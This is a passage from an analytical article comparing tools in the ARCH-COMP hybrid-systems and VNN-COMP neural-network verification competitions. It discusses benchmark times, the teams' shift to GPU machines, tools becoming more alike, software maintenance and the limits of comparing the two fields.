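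PRoTECT's enzyme result covers unlimited time, which is more than the benchmark requires. For the oscillators, its developers added time as a variable of the barrier certificate and found a certificate that covers the required time span. But the solvers were numerically unstable, and the certificate meets its conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. It would need to pass a check like the eigenvalue test to count as a proof.

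Only CORA succeeded on the power grid, which has 15 variables with differential equations and 27 further equations that must hold at every moment. DynIbex can express the problem but covered only the first tenth of the time span. CORA's developers used their knowledge of power grids to evaluate the linearisation error on two smaller subsystems. For the oscillators, they split the starting set into 13 parts and added two artificial guards by hand. These times therefore partly measure how well experts can tune their own tools. The report's text describes CORA as failing on the oscillators, but its results table gives 571 seconds.

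### Two tools for linear systems

Only CORA and JuliaReach took part in the linear category in 2026, and the four researchers who wrote the 2025 report all work on one of these two. Both tools compute flowpipes, although the organisers also accept other methods. These are some of the times in seconds from the 2026 report on linear systems:

| Benchmark | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| Heated block, 125,000 variables | 1,193 | 3,180, at fixed time points only |
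| Clamped beam with changing load, 2,000 variables | 68 | 869 |
| Random system, 100 variables | 37 | 779 |
| Random system, 5,000 variables | 27 | – |
| Spacecraft that may abort at any time up to 240 min | 239 | – |
| Powertrain, 51 variables, full starting set | 227 | 0.009 |
| Brake with 1,001 jumps | 23 | 0.1 |
| Platoon, communication may fail at any time | 25 | 180 |
| Platoon, unlimited time | 162 | – |

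JuliaReach was about 25,000 times faster than CORA on the powertrain. It used time steps between 0.002 and 0.03 seconds, while CORA used 0.0001 seconds, but this probably explains only part of the gap. On the largest heated block that either tool solved, JuliaReach checked the temperature only every 0.02 time units, so it could miss a violation between checks.

The 2026 report considers the random systems, which developers cannot tune their tools for, the best guide to how a tool performs for an ordinary user. CORA solved all six sizes, from 10 to 5,000 variables, and JuliaReach solved the three smallest. (The report's text describes a crash on the system with 100 variables, although its table lists a time.)

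CORA's result for unlimited time uses the same idea as the thermostat search, which stopped when it reached only states it had already explored. The benchmark is a platoon of three vehicles that must keep their distance when communication drops out. CORA took the reachable set at 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1%, and continued computing until the new set lay entirely inside the enlarged one. In effect, CORA found an invariant, as a KeYmaera X user would, but by computation.

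Two tools may implement the same methods. JuliaReach used five algorithms in this category, built on support functions, zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes, and CORA offers a similar range. Toolboxes like these now include methods that were once implemented in separate programs.

Some capabilities also disappear when teams leave. Neither tool solved the heated block with a million variables. *Numerical verification of affine systems with up to a billion dimensions*, by Stanley Bak, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson, had used this benchmark in 2019. No better method appears to have replaced theirs, but Bak and Johnson are now the general chairs of VNN-COMP, and their groups enter tools there.

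### Places and machines in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP teams choose between cloud computers that cost the same to rent. One type has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU). The type that most teams now choose has 32 cores and a GPU. The table shows each tool's place and choice of machine, combining the 2024 and 2025 reports with the one by Ladner and colleagues on 2026:

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
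|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1, GPU | 1, GPU | 1, GPU |
| PyRAT | 2, CPU | 3, CPU | 3, GPU |
| Marabou | 3, CPU | – | – |
| nnenum | 4, CPU | 6, CPU | 11, CPU |
| NNV | 5, CPU | 5, GPU | 5, GPU |
| NeVer2 | 6, GPU | – | – |
| CORA | 7, GPU | 4, GPU | 6, GPU |
| NeuralSAT | 8, GPU | 2, GPU | 4, GPU |
| SobolBox | – | 7, CPU | 12, CPU |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2, GPU |
| Bright | – | – | 7, GPU |
| n2v | – | – | 8, GPU |
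| SuperSimple | – | – | 9, CPU |
| ACT | – | – | 10, GPU |
| Agate | – | – | 13, GPU |

The number of tools grew from eight in 2024 to 13 in 2026. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place ran on machines without a GPU, but in 2026 all of the top eight ran on machines with one. A team gives up half of its processor cores to get a GPU, so this shift is good evidence that developers found a GPU more useful than the extra cores.

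Choosing a machine with a GPU does not imply a particular method. In 2025, NNV used its GPU only for conformal prediction, which gives probabilistic guarantees, and ran its star-set methods on the CPU. Bak's and Johnson's groups each entered an additional tool in 2026. Bak's new tool, Vibecheck, came second, while the older nnenum came eleventh.

NeuralSAT has only partly converged with the other leading tools. Like them, it over-approximates the network to rule out cases, but it organises the search as an SMT solver does and, like PICID, uses each contradiction to exclude similar cases (clause learning). It also needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. It rose from eighth place to second in a year, then fell to fourth. Clause learning can't explain these changes, because the tool had it throughout. A few errors could explain them, since each loses 150 points. This is a reason not to read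 the ranking as a measure of methods.

### Why did the neural tools become more alike?

The simplest explanation is that bound propagation works better on a GPU, and CORA's history supports it. CORA mostly used polynomial zonotopes in 2024, then switched in 2025 to large batches of ordinary zonotopes on the GPU and overtook NNV and nnenum, which had both finished ahead of it. Looser enclosures that a GPU can compute thousands of times seem to work better in this competition than tight ones. In 2024, nnenum added linear bounds similar to CROWN's but stayed on a machine without a GPU. It has dropped in the ranking since then, though it is hard to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the growing number of competitors.

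The choice of benchmarks may reinforce this trend. Participants vote on them, and the main track includes only those that at least half support. The others go into an extended track with its own scoring, so a problem that suits only one unusual tool will probably not count towards the main ranking. Teams also enter only the benchmarks their tools can handle, and CORA entered nine of 25 in 2025. However, α,β-CROWN enters all of them, so a different selection would probably not have changed the winner.

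ARCH-COMP's organisers choose benchmarks in nearly the opposite way. Geretti and colleagues want every tool to be able to solve every problem, so they plan to modify the hardest problems and may add some that suit PRoTECT. This approach makes it easier for unusual tools to stay in the competition.

Developers seem to share ideas more than code. Bright's developers cite the α-CROWN and β-CROWN papers, while CORA and NNV are MATLAB programs that grew out of control research. But α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use Gurobi for some problems, and ACT can use it too. A fault in Gurobi could cause errors in several competing tools at once, just as it could in both NeuralSAT and APTPchecker. Only a tool that searched for violations in some other way could expose such an error.

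The work of maintaining tools is a plausible reason why they disappear, and ARCH-COMP provides direct evidence of that work. In 2026, KeYmaera X's developers introduced a bug when they moved it to a new version of the programming language Scala. KeYmaera X could still complete its proof for the car benchmark, but the bug made it fail a final check that the proved statement matches the original question. JuliaReach's developers had to rewrite parts of their Taylor model libraries, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had made them much slower. Neither change had anything to do with verification methods. In VNN-COMP, each team used to write its own parser for the specification language, which led to small differences in what the tools accepted. The organisers now provide shared parsers. They have also published their evaluation platform, partly because running ever more tools on rented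 machines is expensive.

Finally, teams also leave for reasons other than poor results. Marabou came third in 2024 and has not taken part since. Flow\* was among the fastest nonlinear tools in 2020, its last year in that category, and CROWN-Reach still uses it to verify neural controllers. SAIL's two tools, Venus and VeriNet, were among the top performers on several benchmarks in 2020 but were no longer competing by 2024. Venus used mixed-integer programming, a method that was successful early on but no longer leads.

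GPU-based bounding is the best-supported explanation for tool convergence in VNN-COMP. In ARCH-COMP's linear category, we think convergence is more likely due to which tools were maintained and which left the competition, since neither CORA nor JuliaReach dominates the other.

### Limits of the comparison

The two fields also differ in ways that make it risky to predict one from the other. (These comparisons are our own.)

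Neural verifiers often have to handle many more uncertain inputs. Halving the range of each of the enzyme model's seven variables produces 128 boxes. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range would produce about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. For images, verifiers therefore have to bound the whole input set well or split on the network's units. The heated block has 125,000 variables, but almost all of them start at a known temperature, and those in the heated region share a single unknown one. Its starting set is a line segment, so we can learn little from this benchmark about image classifiers.

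Neural network verification also suits GPUs unusually well, because bounding a layer mostly consists of matrix multiplications. A flowpipe tool must finish one time step before starting the next, and many tools choose the length of each step as they go. Such a tool could still process the parts of a split starting set in parallel. We expect GPUs to help most with problems that need many splits, such as the quadrotor, whose starting set CROWN-Reach divided into 1,024 pieces, and much less with a single long flowpipe.

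Ranking may also push VNN-COMP tools towards one design, because a team that adopts the winner's method can hope to place higher. ARCH-COMP does not rank its tools, so teams can present whatever their tools do best. We cannot measure the effect of ranking, because neither competition has used the other's rules for several years with the same tools.

The largest difference may be that all the tools in VNN-COMP answer the same question. Verifying a ReLU network against linear requirements is decidable, and every tool gives one of the same few answers, so it makes sense to ask which tool settles the most problems, and for one approach to win. Safety of hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so developers choose what to give up. JuliaReach bounds the enzyme concentrations for 20 time units in under a second, PRoTECT looks for a certificate that holds for unlimited time, and KeYmaera X can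 prove a conservation law for every reaction rate. An engineer who needs one of these guarantees cannot simply switch to the tool that is fastest at providing another.
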